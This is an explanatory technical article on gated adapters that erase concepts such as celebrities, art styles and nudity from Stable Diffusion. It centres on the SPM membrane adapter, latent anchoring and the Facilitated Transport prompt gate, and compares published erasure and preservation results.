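# Gated adapters for concept erasure in text-to-image diffusion models

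## How concept erasure, adapters and gates work

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept (the target concept), such as a named celebrity, an artist's style or nudity. Anything the model should still produce as before is a non-target concept. One family of techniques, gated erasure adapters, leaves the original model unchanged and attaches a small module that suppresses the target. A function called the gate sets how strongly the module acts. Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly released model from 2022, and most published figures come from the people who built the methods.

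### From prompt to image

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, a network receives images with random noise mixed in and learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes part of the noise it predicts at each step. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process from pixel space, where it is slow and needs a lot of computation, to a compressed "latent" version of the image. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion follows this design, and erasure experiments on it commonly run 50 denoising steps.

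A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a text encoder turns the tokens into vectors called token embeddings. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a separate model that maps texts and images into a shared space, where an image lies close to a sentence describing it. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the encoder has about 123 million parameters and the denoising network, a U-Net, has about 860 million.

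The U-Net combines text and image information in its cross-attention layers. Each layer computes queries Q = W_Q φ from its image features φ, and keys K = W_K E and values V = W_V E from the token embeddings E. Its output is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the key vectors. The layer compares the query at each image position with every token's key, and uses the results to compute a weighted average of the tokens' values for that position. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights for Google's Imagen model and found that the pixels of a bear attend to the word "bear". They also found that the early denoising steps fix the structure of the picture, so a correction made in later steps can do little to change the layout.

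These models are sensitive to small changes in their inputs. Hertz and colleagues note that adding "white" to "dog" often changes the dog's shape, and that the same prompt gives drastically different images under two random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise). Comparing an erased model with its original therefore means very little unless both use the same seed.

Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use transformers in place of the U-Net, and predict a direction from noise to image rather than the noise itself (Ziv and Sharif, 2026, *Haste Makes Waste?*). Edits that target cross-attention in older models go into the first text-processing layers of these newer ones. Ziv and Sharif warn that the assumptions behind older erasure methods may not carry over.

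### Why owners erase after training, and what else changes

Image generators learn from pictures collected across the web, including copyrighted characters, private people and sexual images. Cleaning the data and retraining is expensive and works only partly. Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, but *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that explicit output fell by less than 30% compared with version 1.4. Filters that check finished images avoid the cost of retraining, but a user who holds the model can switch them off. Concept erasure is a middle course that changes what the trained model does with the target concept.

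Many methods erase a concept by making the model produce a surrogate concept instead. For a named actor, the surrogate may be "a person". Some methods use an empty prompt, including Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), an influential method from 2023. Let v(c) be the original model's prediction for the target concept and v(∅) its prediction for an empty prompt. ESD trains the edited model to predict v(∅) − η(v(c) − v(∅)) when given the target prompt, where η sets the strength. The difference in brackets is the direction in which the concept's name shifts the original model's prediction, and ESD trains the edited model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction.

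The new weights then apply to every prompt. If an edit adds ΔW to a weight matrix, the layer's response to any token embedding e shifts by ΔW·e, and nothing forces that shift to be zero for tokens unrelated to the target. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) turned this problem into a formal result in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*. Lyu and colleagues showed the practical effect in 2023. After ESD had erased Snoopy, they compared the edited model's images of other things with the original model's, using a distance, explained below, that is 0 for statistically identical sets. The distance was 129.07 for Mickey Mouse, 72.18 for Pikachu and 55.18 for "legislator", an unrelated word they picked at random.

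### Adapters, LoRA and the gated form

An adapter is a small set of added parameters that changes a layer's output while the original weights stay frozen. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, LoRA adds ΔW = BA, where B is d_out × r, A is r × d_in, and the rank r is much smaller than either dimension. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 LoRA has 8,000 parameters, compared with a million in the matrix itself. The membrane adapter of Lyu and colleagues has rank one, the lowest possible. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of erasure adapter, made of two small convolution layers with a nonlinearity between them.

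A gate multiplies whatever the adapter contributes:

layer output = original output + gate × adapter output

Suppose one number in a layer's original output is 3.0 and the adapter contributes −2.0. With the gate at 1, the result is 1.0. With the gate at 0, it is 3.0, exactly what the original model would have computed, and if the gate is 0 in every layer at every step, the same seed gives the same image as the original model. With the gate at 0.2, the result is 2.6, and the model is still weakly edited. The altered value feeds the next layer, where another adapter may add a fifth of its own correction, and this repeats over dozens of denoising steps.

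Some published formulas are equivalent to a gated adapter but written differently. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) introduced GLoCE, which blends original features X with replacement features X′ as (1 − s)X + sX′. This equals X + s(X′ − X), so s is the gate and X′ − X is the adapter output. GRACE also multiplies by a second factor that depends on the denoising step.

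Many designs, including GLoCE and GRACE, compute the gate with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching either, so the model never exactly returns to the original. In GRACE the gate is σ(40(E − τ)), where E, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the current features point in the target's direction, and τ is a threshold. The gate is about 0.12 when E is 0.05 below the threshold and about 0.02 when it is 0.1 below. Whether the difference from the original model is visible depends on how large the adapter's output is on harmless input. Designers often keep that output small by training or calibrating on anchor concepts, which are non-target concepts chosen to preserve the model's behaviour.

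One drawback of gating that seldom gets much attention is that the adapter has to stay separate from the model's weights, because its strength changes with the input. An owner can merge an ordinary LoRA into the weights once and ship a single file, but a user who holds the files of a gated model can presumably remove the adapter. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists "module disabling" among the weaknesses of methods that leave the underlying model unchanged. The objection seems to apply to gated adapters too, including the one proposed in that paper.

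### What a gate reads, and how it goes wrong

Gates differ mainly in their input.

Some gates read the whole prompt, condense it into one description, compare that with the target concept and produce a single strength for the entire image. The gate in *Gaussian Core LoRA* and the gate Lyu's group attached to the membrane adapter both work this way. Such a gate can run once, before denoising starts, but it cannot treat parts of the image differently.

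Other gates, such as the residual attention gate in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser*, take the prompt's tokens as input. A token-level gate can act on the two tokens of a celebrity's name without changing the rest of the sentence. It has to learn from context, because a first name on its own may belong to someone the model should still draw.

A gate can also use image features during generation. GLoCE computes a value at each position, so the gate can open over one face and stay nearly shut over the face beside it. GRACE averages the features across the image and computes one value per layer. These gates respond to the emerging image however the prompt is worded, though in the earliest steps that image is mostly noise. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a spatial gate that uses both text and image information. It first picks out tokens that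 still carry the erased concept, then finds the pixels attending to them.

A gate can fail in two ways, whatever its input. In a false activation, it opens when nobody has requested the target concept. This likely causes spillover, an unwanted change to images of non-target concepts. In a missed activation, it stays closed or nearly closed when someone has requested the target concept. This likely causes leakage, meaning that the erased concept still appears.

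A gate can open correctly and the image can still be wrong. If the adapter is too weak, the erased concept still appears even when the gate is fully open. If a prompt names an erased celebrity alongside a permitted one, the gate should open, but the adapter may distort both faces.

In an ablation by Lee and colleagues, the GLoCE gate made the model much better at preserving the celebrities it should keep and slightly worse at erasing the others. They erased 50 celebrities and used prompts that paired an erased celebrity with one the model should keep. With the gate, a face-recognition program identified the kept celebrities in 95.17% of cases and the erased ones in 1.17%. Without it, the correction always applied in full, and the figures were 74.83% and 0.67%.

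Erasure methods in general still have two problems. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark that tested five methods in five domains, found that erased concepts came back when a prompt described them indirectly, and that models failed to draw permitted things that look like the erased concept.

### How researchers measure erasure

No single number covers both removal and preservation, so papers report several.

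| Measure | What it computes | For the target concept | For non-target concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | Similarity between an image and a text in CLIP's shared space | Lower is better | Higher is better |
| CLIP error rate | Share of images from target prompts that CLIP, choosing between target and surrogate, assigns to the surrogate | Higher is better | Not used |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), against the original model | Distance between the erased model's images and the original model's | Not used | Lower is better |
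| FID, against photographs | Distance between images generated from captions and real photographs | Not used | Lower is better |
| Kernel inception distance | A related distance, steadier on small sets of images | Not used | Lower is better |
| Celebrity-detector accuracy | Share of images in which a face-recognition program's first guess is the person named in the prompt | Lower is better | Higher is better |
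| Nudity-detector count | Exposed body parts found in images from a fixed list of prompts | Lower is better | Not used |
| Attack success rate | Share of prompts, written or optimized to bring the concept back, that succeed | Lower is better | Not used |

FID passes two sets of images through the Inception recognition network and summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features. FID is then ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½). Kernel inception distance compares the features using a kernel function and does not assume that they follow a normal distribution.

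FID depends heavily on which images a model's output is compared with. In the Snoopy experiment of 2023, ESD's FID against photographs was 13.68, hardly worse than the unedited model's 13.24, but its images of Mickey Mouse had an FID of 129.07 against the unedited model's. An edited model can even score better than the original against photographs. Lee and colleagues report 12.40 for MACE, an erasure method that merges many LoRAs, after it had erased 50 celebrities, compared with 14.04 for unedited Stable Diffusion. A good FID against photographs is therefore weak evidence that a gate stayed shut. The CLIP score can similarly miss changes to particular concepts when researchers compute it on everyday captions. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses this score as a sign of overall usability and adds a separate test for related concepts, for example whether a model that has lost "gun" can still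 draw a camera.

CLIP scores from different papers may not share a scale. Lyu's group reports 74.43 for Snoopy on the unedited model, while Lee's reports 31.34 for everyday captions on the same model. The gap almost certainly comes from a scaling factor rather than from the images. CLIP score and CLIP error rate can also give conflicting results. Concept Ablation, another 2023 method, lowered Snoopy's score from 74.43 to 59.81, but its error rate was only 5.50%, so CLIP still matched nearly every image to Snoopy rather than to the surrogate.

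Detectors give more concrete measurements, but their results depend on their settings. The usual nudity test runs the NudeNet detector on images generated from I2P, a list of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images without explicitly describing them. At a confidence threshold of 0.6, Lee and colleagues counted 743 exposed body parts in images from Stable Diffusion v1.4. Ziv and Sharif set the threshold at 0.2, use more explicit prompts and report the share of images flagged, so their figures and Lee's aren't directly comparable. Celebrity detectors miss some faces even before erasure. The unedited model scores about 91%, which is the practical ceiling for people the method should preserve.

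Attack success rate needs the most care because papers use the term for different tests. Some count only prompts that an attack program has optimized. *Gaussian Core LoRA* also applies the term to ordinary I2P prompts, where it means the share of images that a classifier marks as unsafe. Among optimized attacks, the choice of program can also change the rate greatly. In the GLoCE paper's comparison, Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 4.26% of its attacks on MACE, while UnlearnDiff succeeded in 66.90%.

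## The one-dimensional membrane adapter and latent anchoring

Lyu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Alibaba, released the concept-SemiPermeable Membrane (SPM) in December 2023 and published it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. The name compares the adapter to a cell membrane, which lets some substances through and blocks others. The complete system also has a separate gate, Facilitated Transport, that scores the whole prompt and scales the adapter up or down. Unless noted otherwise, the group's results below come from the complete system, so they are only partly due to the adapter and its training.

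### Two vectors in each layer

In each layer it modifies, SPM adds one term to the original computation:

y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig

Here x is the layer's input, a list of n numbers, and W is the frozen weight matrix, with m rows and n columns. The vector v_sig, which the paper calls the erasing signal, has m numbers and sets the direction in which the adapter moves the layer's output. The vector v_reg, the regulator, has n numbers, and its dot product with x is a single number that sets how far the output moves. Both vectors are fixed after training, so only x varies from prompt to prompt. In LoRA form, the change to W is the rank-one matrix ΔW = v_sig v_regᵀ.

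The formula already has the gated form, with v_reg · x as the gate and v_sig as the adapter output. For example, suppose W leaves its input unchanged, v_reg = (1, −0.5), and v_sig = (−1, 0.4).

| Input x | Regulator value v_reg · x | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target concept | 1.0 | (0, 0.4) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a close neighbour | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.8) |
| (0.5, 1), an unrelated concept | 0 | (0.5, 1) |
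| (0, 1), another unrelated concept | −0.5 | (0.5, 0.8) |

The adapter removes the target's first component, applies half of that correction to the neighbour and leaves one unrelated concept unchanged. It also shifts the last input in the opposite direction, although that input has nothing in common with the target.

The regulator is only a weak gate because it has no threshold and its value can be negative or greater than 1. Doubling the input doubles the correction. The value is zero only when x is at right angles to v_reg, and in a layer with hundreds of inputs, almost no real embedding is. Nearly every prompt therefore gets some correction, and training has to make it small.

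Concepts with similar embeddings are hard to separate. The regulator values of two inputs x₁ and x₂ can differ by at most ‖v_reg‖ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖, so to give Snoopy a value of 1 and Mickey a value of 0 in the same layer, v_reg must be at least as long as 1/‖x₁ − x₂‖. Closer embeddings therefore require a longer v_reg, which tends to respond more strongly to other inputs too.

Any LoRA depends on its input in this way, but the effect is easier to see with SPM because each layer has only one such number per input. The adapters go into the linear and convolution layers of the U-Net, so x is a token embedding in some layers and a set of image features in others. The adapters for one concept add about 0.05% to the model's parameters. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, that is roughly 430,000 parameters, or about 1.7 megabytes at four bytes each. Before training, v_sig is zero and v_reg is random, so the model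 is identical to the original.

### The erasing loss

Training changes the noise the model predicts when the prompt names the target. Let ε(c) be the original model's prediction for a concept c, given a noisy image at some denoising step, and let ε_M(c) be the prediction with the adapter attached. With c_tar as the target concept and c_sur as the surrogate concept, the erasing loss is the average over noisy images and steps of

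‖ε_M(c_tar) − [ε(c_sur) − η(ε(c_tar) − ε(c_sur))]‖²

The expression in square brackets is the goal. Suppose one component of the original prediction is 0.6 for "Snoopy" and 0.5 for the surrogate. With η = 0, the goal is 0.5, equal to the surrogate's value. With η = 1, it is 0.4, as far below the surrogate's value as Snoopy's is above it. With η = 3, it is 0.2.

By default, Lyu's group used an empty prompt as the surrogate and set η to 1, which gives SPM the same goal as ESD at its usual strength. The large differences between the two methods' results must therefore come from which parameters they train and for how long, how SPM protects other concepts, and the prompt gate.

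An owner can also name a surrogate, and the group's sample images show Wonder Woman turning into the actress Gal Gadot and Luke Skywalker into Darth Vader. *SELECT* (2025) compared five kinds of surrogate on 10 target concepts. Surrogates that overlapped with the target gave the weakest erasure but did less harm to other concepts, while distant, unrelated ones suppressed the target more strongly but did the most harm. With an empty prompt, the owner doesn't have to find a good surrogate for something as vague as an artistic style.

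### How latent anchoring protects other concepts

The erasing loss alone doesn't prevent the adapter from changing other concepts. Earlier methods dealt with this by rehearsing. In the SPM comparison, for example, Concept Ablation used 200 ChatGPT-written prompts and 1,000 generated images for each surrogate. Lyu and colleagues argue that a few thousand written prompts cover too little of what the model can draw and bias it toward what the prompts describe.

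Latent anchoring takes its anchor concepts directly from the text encoder's embedding space, so it needs neither written prompts nor images. Ideally, the adapter would leave the predicted noise unchanged for every possible embedding, but checking them all is impossible. The method therefore samples embeddings c with probability

P(c) ∝ (1 − |cos(c, c_tar)|)^α

and penalizes any change in the model's prediction for them:

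L_anc = average of ‖ε_M(c) − ε(c)‖²

The total loss is L_era + λL_anc, the erasing loss plus the weighted anchoring loss. The group set α to 1 and λ to 1,000, and trained for 3,000 steps with four anchor embeddings per step.

At α = 1, a near concept whose embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with the target gets a weight of 0.1, and a far concept with a cosine of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.9, so training samples the far concept nine times as often. If these were the only two candidates, the 12,000 anchor samples would include about 1,200 of the near concept and 10,800 of the far one. Raising α to 2 changes the weights to 0.01 and 0.81, which makes the far concept 81 times as likely to be sampled. At α = 0, both are equally likely.

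Protection is deliberately weaker near the target. If training anchored "Mickey Mouse" while erasing "Mickey", one loss would preserve the character and the other would remove it. Training therefore samples synonyms less often as anchors, which lets the erasure spread to them. In the group's sample images, an adapter for "Mickey" also removes "Mickey Mouse" and largely preserves an ordinary mouse. An adapter for Batman largely spares other characters whose names end in "man".

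But cosine similarity cannot distinguish another name for the target from a different concept that resembles it. Lyu and colleagues give the example that erasing Mickey Mouse also visibly alters Minnie. They leave open whether this is a fault, since an owner who wants Mickey removed may also want his round black ears removed, but it is clearly a fault for an owner who has to keep Minnie.

CLIP can place a concept that the erasure should cover farther from the target than one it should spare. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, measured distances of 0.419 between "dog" and "cat" and 0.539 between "dog" and "guide dog". If these are distances between unit vectors, the cosines are about 0.91 and 0.85. When the target is "dog", latent anchoring would then sample "guide dog" about 1.7 times as often as "cat".

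Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) also object to the embeddings themselves. In *SPEED*, a method that edits the model's weights with a formula, they describe SPM as adding random noise to embeddings. They argue that many of the resulting points correspond to no coherent image, so protecting them wastes effort. Their own ablation only partly supports this. They erased Van Gogh with their method and measured the average FID of four other artists' styles against the original model. It was 38.02 with no extra embeddings, 32.62 with randomly perturbed ones and 29.35 with noise restricted to directions that preserve meaning, so random noise gave more than half of the benefit. The ablation did not include SPM, whose larger and less constrained sampling could behave differently.

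### Erasing Snoopy

SPM's main single-concept test was the same Snoopy experiment, on Stable Diffusion v1.4, in which ESD heavily altered other concepts. To find concepts that erasing Snoopy was likely to affect, Lyu's group searched the CLIP tokenizer's vocabulary for those closest to Snoopy and chose Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu. They added "dog", the broader category, and the unrelated "legislator". They put each concept into 80 prompt templates, such as "graffiti of the {concept}", and generated 10 images per template, or 800 per concept. The FID values compare these images with the original model's.

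| Concept and measure | Original model | ESD | SPM with prompt gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, CLIP error rate (higher means more erased) | 0.62 | 77.62 | 20.12 |
| Snoopy, CLIP score (lower means more erased) | 74.43 | 44.50 | 55.48 |
| Mickey, FID | – | 129.07 | 28.39 |
| SpongeBob, FID | – | 113.90 | 30.75 |
| Pikachu, FID | – | 72.18 | 18.61 |
| Dog, FID | – | 45.94 | 10.11 |
| Legislator, FID | – | 55.18 | 7.40 |

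SPM changed the other concepts far less than ESD did. Its FID was less than a seventh of ESD's for legislator and less than a quarter for Mickey. The damage was also smaller for concepts less similar to Snoopy, as one would expect from latent anchoring. But the prompt gate could produce the same pattern, because it opens wider for prompts that resemble the target.

SPM did much worse than ESD at removal, as measured by CLIP. CLIP matched about four in five of SPM's Snoopy images to Snoopy rather than to the surrogate, compared with fewer than one in four of ESD's. SPM's developers argue that their sample images show sufficient erasure, and that pushing the CLIP score lower mostly changes other parts of the picture, such as the background. A prompt for Snoopy graffiti, for example, should still produce graffiti after Snoopy is erased.

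A study by Li and colleagues offers some indirect support for this. They asked 30 people whether Snoopy had disappeared from images made with their own method, and 98.20% of the votes were yes. That method's CLIP score for Snoopy was 23.50 on their scale, almost the same as the 23.72 they measured for SPM. So people can find an erasure convincing even when its CLIP score is middling. The viewers did not rate any SPM images, though, and two methods with equal scores may leave different traces of Snoopy.

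### What other groups found

Li and colleagues also repeated the Snoopy test with fewer denoising steps. The complete SPM system had FIDs of 31.21 for Mickey, 31.96 for SpongeBob and 19.82 for Pikachu, close to the original figures. Mickey's FID rose to 43.03 when they switched off the prompt gate.

The comparison with rival methods held up less well. Concept Ablation had an FID of 110.85 for Mickey in the 2023 results but 37.08 in Li's run, which was better than SPM without its prompt gate. Unified Concept Editing, which computes new cross-attention weights in one step, reached 24.87 and had a slightly lower CLIP score for Snoopy than SPM. By 2025, a one-step weight edit could match SPM on the example SPM had used to show its strengths, at least when a group with a competing method ran the test. Part of SPM's early lead probably came from how the first comparison set up the older methods.

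Xue and colleagues report much worse results for SPM. They used a language model to list synonyms and close neighbours of 50 objects, characters and celebrities, and a vision-language model to judge whether each concept still appeared in the images. After SPM erased an object, its held-out neighbours were recognizable in 15.45% of cases, down from 80.63% with the original model, and the target was still recognizable in 36.00%. After ESD, the same neighbours were recognizable in 69.89% of cases and the target in 3.33%.

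These figures are hard to reconcile with the results of other tests. *SPARE* (2026) lists SPM's scores on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of styles and objects that uses trained classifiers.

| SPM on UnlearnCanvas | Erasing a style | Erasing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Erased concept no longer recognized | 60.94% | 71.25% |
| Other concepts of the same kind recognized | 92.39% | 90.79% |
| Concepts of the other kind recognized | 84.33% | 81.65% |

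Here SPM preserves well and erases only moderately, as in the Snoopy experiment. *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models* (2025) also shows that SPM avoided the mix-ups ESD caused among similar flowers. For example, after ESD had erased "Blanket Flower", a prompt for the flower black-eyed Susan produced a girl with a black eye.

Xue deliberately chose neighbours close to the target, and latent anchoring protects those least. That explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since ESD has no such protection and still kept most of them. Different training settings, or a run without the prompt gate, seem likely to explain part of the rest. In all the tests, SPM at its default strength often left something that automatic judges still recognized as the target.

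### Adapter size and erasure strength

To test whether a rank-one adapter is too small to erase a concept fully, Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey with adapters of 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions.

| Dimensions | Mickey, CLIP error rate | Snoopy, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.50 | 31.28 | 7.40 | 10.67 |
| 2 | 15.25 | 32.08 | 8.43 | 11.94 |
| 4 | 14.88 | 31.21 | 7.53 | 10.69 |
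| 8 | 16.62 | 32.04 | 7.96 | 10.99 |

Using eight times as many parameters raised the error rate by only about three points, and the other columns show no trend. Even with one dimension per layer, the adapter has a separate pair of vectors in every adapted layer, which may be plenty for a cartoon character. The test covers only that character, so it provides little evidence about broader concepts such as a style.

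The strength η made more difference. For Snoopy the group tried four values:

| η | Snoopy, CLIP error rate | Mickey, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.13 | 27.06 | 9.76 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 20.12 | 28.39 | 10.11 | 7.40 |
| 3 | 31.75 | 28.90 | 11.65 | 8.66 |
| 10 | 41.38 | 29.80 | 12.57 | 10.08 |

Going from η = 1 to η = 10 doubled the error rate and added less than 3 points to each of these FIDs. That seems worthwhile for an owner who cares mainly about removing Snoopy, and the default of 1 seems somewhat low for that purpose. Even at η = 10, SPM's error rate stayed well below ESD's 77.62, although both methods have the same goal at η = 1. The anchoring penalty may limit SPM's erasure, because a correction strong enough to remove Snoopy completely would also shift the predictions for nearby anchors.

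### Artistic styles and single paintings

SPM scored better at removing artistic styles than at removing Snoopy. The style tests used 20 prompts per artist and 20 images per prompt. Lyu's group recommends doubling the adapter's strength for styles. After erasing Picasso, SPM had a CLIP score of 49.22 on Picasso prompts, compared with 57.45 for ESD. For Van Gogh, ESD scored slightly lower, at 50.64 compared with 51.80 for SPM.

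Other artists' styles also changed less under SPM than under ESD. When Van Gogh was erased, Picasso's style had an FID of 35.39 under SPM and 94.88 under ESD. SPM's FIDs for Rembrandt (56.12) and Caravaggio (62.20) were much higher than its values for cartoon characters in the Snoopy test. This may be partly because the artist image sets were half the size, and FID tends to be higher with fewer images. The stronger adapter setting is another likely cause.

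Image generators can also memorize a famous picture and reproduce it almost exactly. Erasing the artist's entire style would be excessive for an owner who wants to remove only one such painting. The group erased two paintings separately and compared the edited model's images with the original model's using SSCD, a model built to detect copied images. An SSCD score near 1 means the two images are nearly the same.

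| Prompt | After erasing *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* | After erasing *The Starry Night* |
|---|---|---|
| The erased painting | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Two other works by the same artist | 0.77 and 0.75 | 0.87 and 0.84 |
| Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Monet's *Water Lilies* | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Both paintings essentially disappeared, and the Vermeer hardly changed. The artists' other works changed more than Vermeer's or Monet's, so the effect again weakens with distance from the target. A low SSCD score means only that the new image is not a copy of the old one, so the edited model might still draw a recognizable great wave. Two paintings are also a small sample.

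### Moving an adapter to another model

The many community versions fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion v1 keep its layer shapes and have similar weights, so an SPM trained on v1.4 can be added to any of them without retraining. If the new model's matrix is W̃, the layer computes W̃x + (v_reg · x) v_sig, with the same two vectors. A model with different layer sizes, such as Stable Diffusion XL, needs its own adapter because the vectors do not fit.

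SPM saves time through this reuse. Lyu and colleagues report that training, including data preparation, takes 1.2 GPU hours per concept for SPM, 0.7 for ESD and 0.4 for Concept Ablation. Erasing 20 concepts from a single model therefore takes 24 hours with SPM, 14 with ESD and 8 with Concept Ablation. For five compatible models, SPM still takes 24 hours, while ESD takes 70 and Concept Ablation takes 40. The saving is real only if a transferred adapter works about as well as one trained on the model itself.

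The evidence that adapters transfer between models is thin. The group moved adapters to Stable Diffusion v1.5 and three popular community models, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper, but presented only sample images, without error rates or FIDs. The target is gone from many of the images. With a cat adapter, cartoonish cats vanished or turned into people, some with cat ears. The group also reports that a nudity adapter failed on a community model until they doubled its strength.

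Later measurements of a different module suggest how much protection can be lost in a transfer. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced S-GRACE, which erases a concept by retraining the text encoder and is separate from the GRACE adapter. The encoder was trained to erase nudity on v1.4 and then moved unchanged to other models. An optimized attack succeeded 12.68% of the time on v1.4, 22.70% on v1.5, 23.24% on the community model Protogen and 43.97% on Dreamshaper. Without the new encoder, the rates were between 83% and 100%. Most attacks still failed on every model, but the success rate nearly doubled even on v1.5, a close relative of v1.4. SPM alters the U-Net rather than the text encoder, so its losses could be larger or smaller, and sample images alone would not reveal a drop of this size.

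Portability also makes an SPM easy to remove. For this reason, *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls SPM less robust and less practical than methods that alter the model. Merging v_sig v_regᵀ into W would prevent removal, but the merged model would lose the prompt gate and keep only the weak gate in the regulator.

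## Gates that score the whole prompt

Latent anchoring makes an SPM adapter's correction smaller on other concepts, but it rarely makes it zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore added a gate that works outside the layers. Facilitated Transport reads the prompt p, gives the adapter a single number γ, and multiplies the adapter's output by that number in every layer and at every denoising step:

y = Wx + γ(p) (v_reg · x) v_sig

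The regulator inside each layer still responds to its own input, so its value is multiplied by γ. If the regulator applies half of the correction to a neighbouring concept and γ is 0.5, the neighbour gets a quarter of the correction.

### How Facilitated Transport sets its value

The gate takes the larger of two scores:

γ(p) = max(s_f, s_t)

The first, s_f, is the cosine similarity between the whole prompt and the target's name in CLIP's text space. The second, s_t, is the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt.

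The gate uses the token share because the cosine drops when a prompt contains much besides the name. The group's example is a prompt for a swirling night sky above a village, in the style of Van Gogh. Its cosine with "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, although the owner would want the adapter at full strength. Every token of the name is in the prompt, so the share is 1 and the gate opens fully.

The table compares that prompt with three constructed ones. Only the 0.46 cosine comes from the paper. The others are illustrative guesses, and the token shares assume that each word of a name is one token.

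| Target | Prompt | Cosine | Token share | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | The night sky prompt, which names the artist | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Tom Cruise | "a portrait of Tom Hanks" | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Van Gogh | "the Dutch painter who cut off his ear" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Van Gogh | "a bowl of soup on a table" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

Tom Hanks shares one of two tokens with Tom Cruise, so the gate is at least 0.5 regardless of the cosine. A prompt for a cruise ship would open it just as far. The description of Van Gogh does refer to the target, but no token matches, so the gate depends only on the cosine. In this illustration, the adapter acts more strongly on the prompt for Tom Hanks, who is not a target, than on the description of Van Gogh.

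The soup prompt has nothing to do with Van Gogh and still gets 15% of the correction. Facilitated Transport has no threshold, so in practice its gate weakens the adapter but seldom switches it off. The gate closes completely only when the prompt shares no token with the name and the cosine is zero or less. Short prompts can score very high. The distances that Xue and colleagues measured suggest a cosine of about 0.91 between "dog" and "cat". If Facilitated Transport compared the two words in the same way, an adapter for dogs would run at about nine-tenths of its strength on the prompt "cat".

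A half-open gate doesn't necessarily ruin the image. In sample images from Lyu's group, an ordinary mouse is largely preserved after "Mickey Mouse" is erased, even though "mouse" is one of the name's two words and the gate should therefore be at least 0.5. Much of this protection must come from the adapter's own selectivity. The group shows no such images for two celebrities who share a name.

The gate also responds to the prompt rather than the image. In one of the group's failure cases, the prompt contains "Mickey" but the original model doesn't draw him. The gate opens anyway, and the adapter alters an image that had nothing to erase.

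The group recommends doubling γ for artistic styles, but this also doubles the unwanted part, so a harmless prompt at 0.15 would move to 0.30. For nudity, the published γ is 2.0, and the adapter cut the number of exposed body parts on the I2P prompts by 85.3%. Those prompts mostly avoid explicit words, so the reduction could be good evidence that the cosine alone detects a target the prompt doesn't name. Alternatively, the group may have held γ at 2 for every prompt, in which case the gate played no part.

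### What each safeguard contributed

The clearest evidence on this gate is an ablation of SPM's two safeguards, latent anchoring during training and the gate during generation. The group erased Mickey with and without each one. FID compares the generated images with the original model's, except in the last row, where it compares them with photographs.

| Measure | Original model | Neither safeguard | Anchoring only | Gate only | Both |
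|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey, CLIP score (lower means more erased) | 71.94 | 45.68 | 53.67 | 54.06 | 63.04 |
| Mickey, CLIP error rate (higher means more erased) | 2.50 | 78.88 | 35.12 | 41.12 | 13.50 |
| Snoopy, FID | – | 103.50 | 50.33 | 42.25 | 31.28 |
| SpongeBob, FID | – | 120.97 | 57.35 | 44.54 | 36.02 |
| Pikachu, FID | – | 98.70 | 42.69 | 35.61 | 25.62 |
| Dog, FID | – | 37.80 | 16.52 | 17.69 | 7.40 |
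| Legislator, FID | – | 60.61 | 27.29 | 28.34 | 10.67 |
| Everyday captions, FID against photographs | 13.24 | 13.66 | 13.12 | 13.28 | 13.25 |

Without safeguards, the adapter does a lot of damage, even to "legislator". Together the safeguards cut Snoopy's FID by 70%. Each also works on its own, and the gate compares well with anchoring. The gate alone gave lower FIDs than anchoring alone for the three cartoon characters but a higher error rate for Mickey, and the two differed little on dog and legislator. The result for the cartoon characters is a little surprising, since a gate based on similarity should open widest for the target's closest neighbours. It is consistent with a later run by Li and colleagues, in which Mickey changed more when they switched off the gate.

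The drawback is weaker erasure of the target. Mickey's error rate fell from 78.88% to 13.50%, so CLIP still matched 86.5% of the complete system's images to Mickey rather than to the surrogate.

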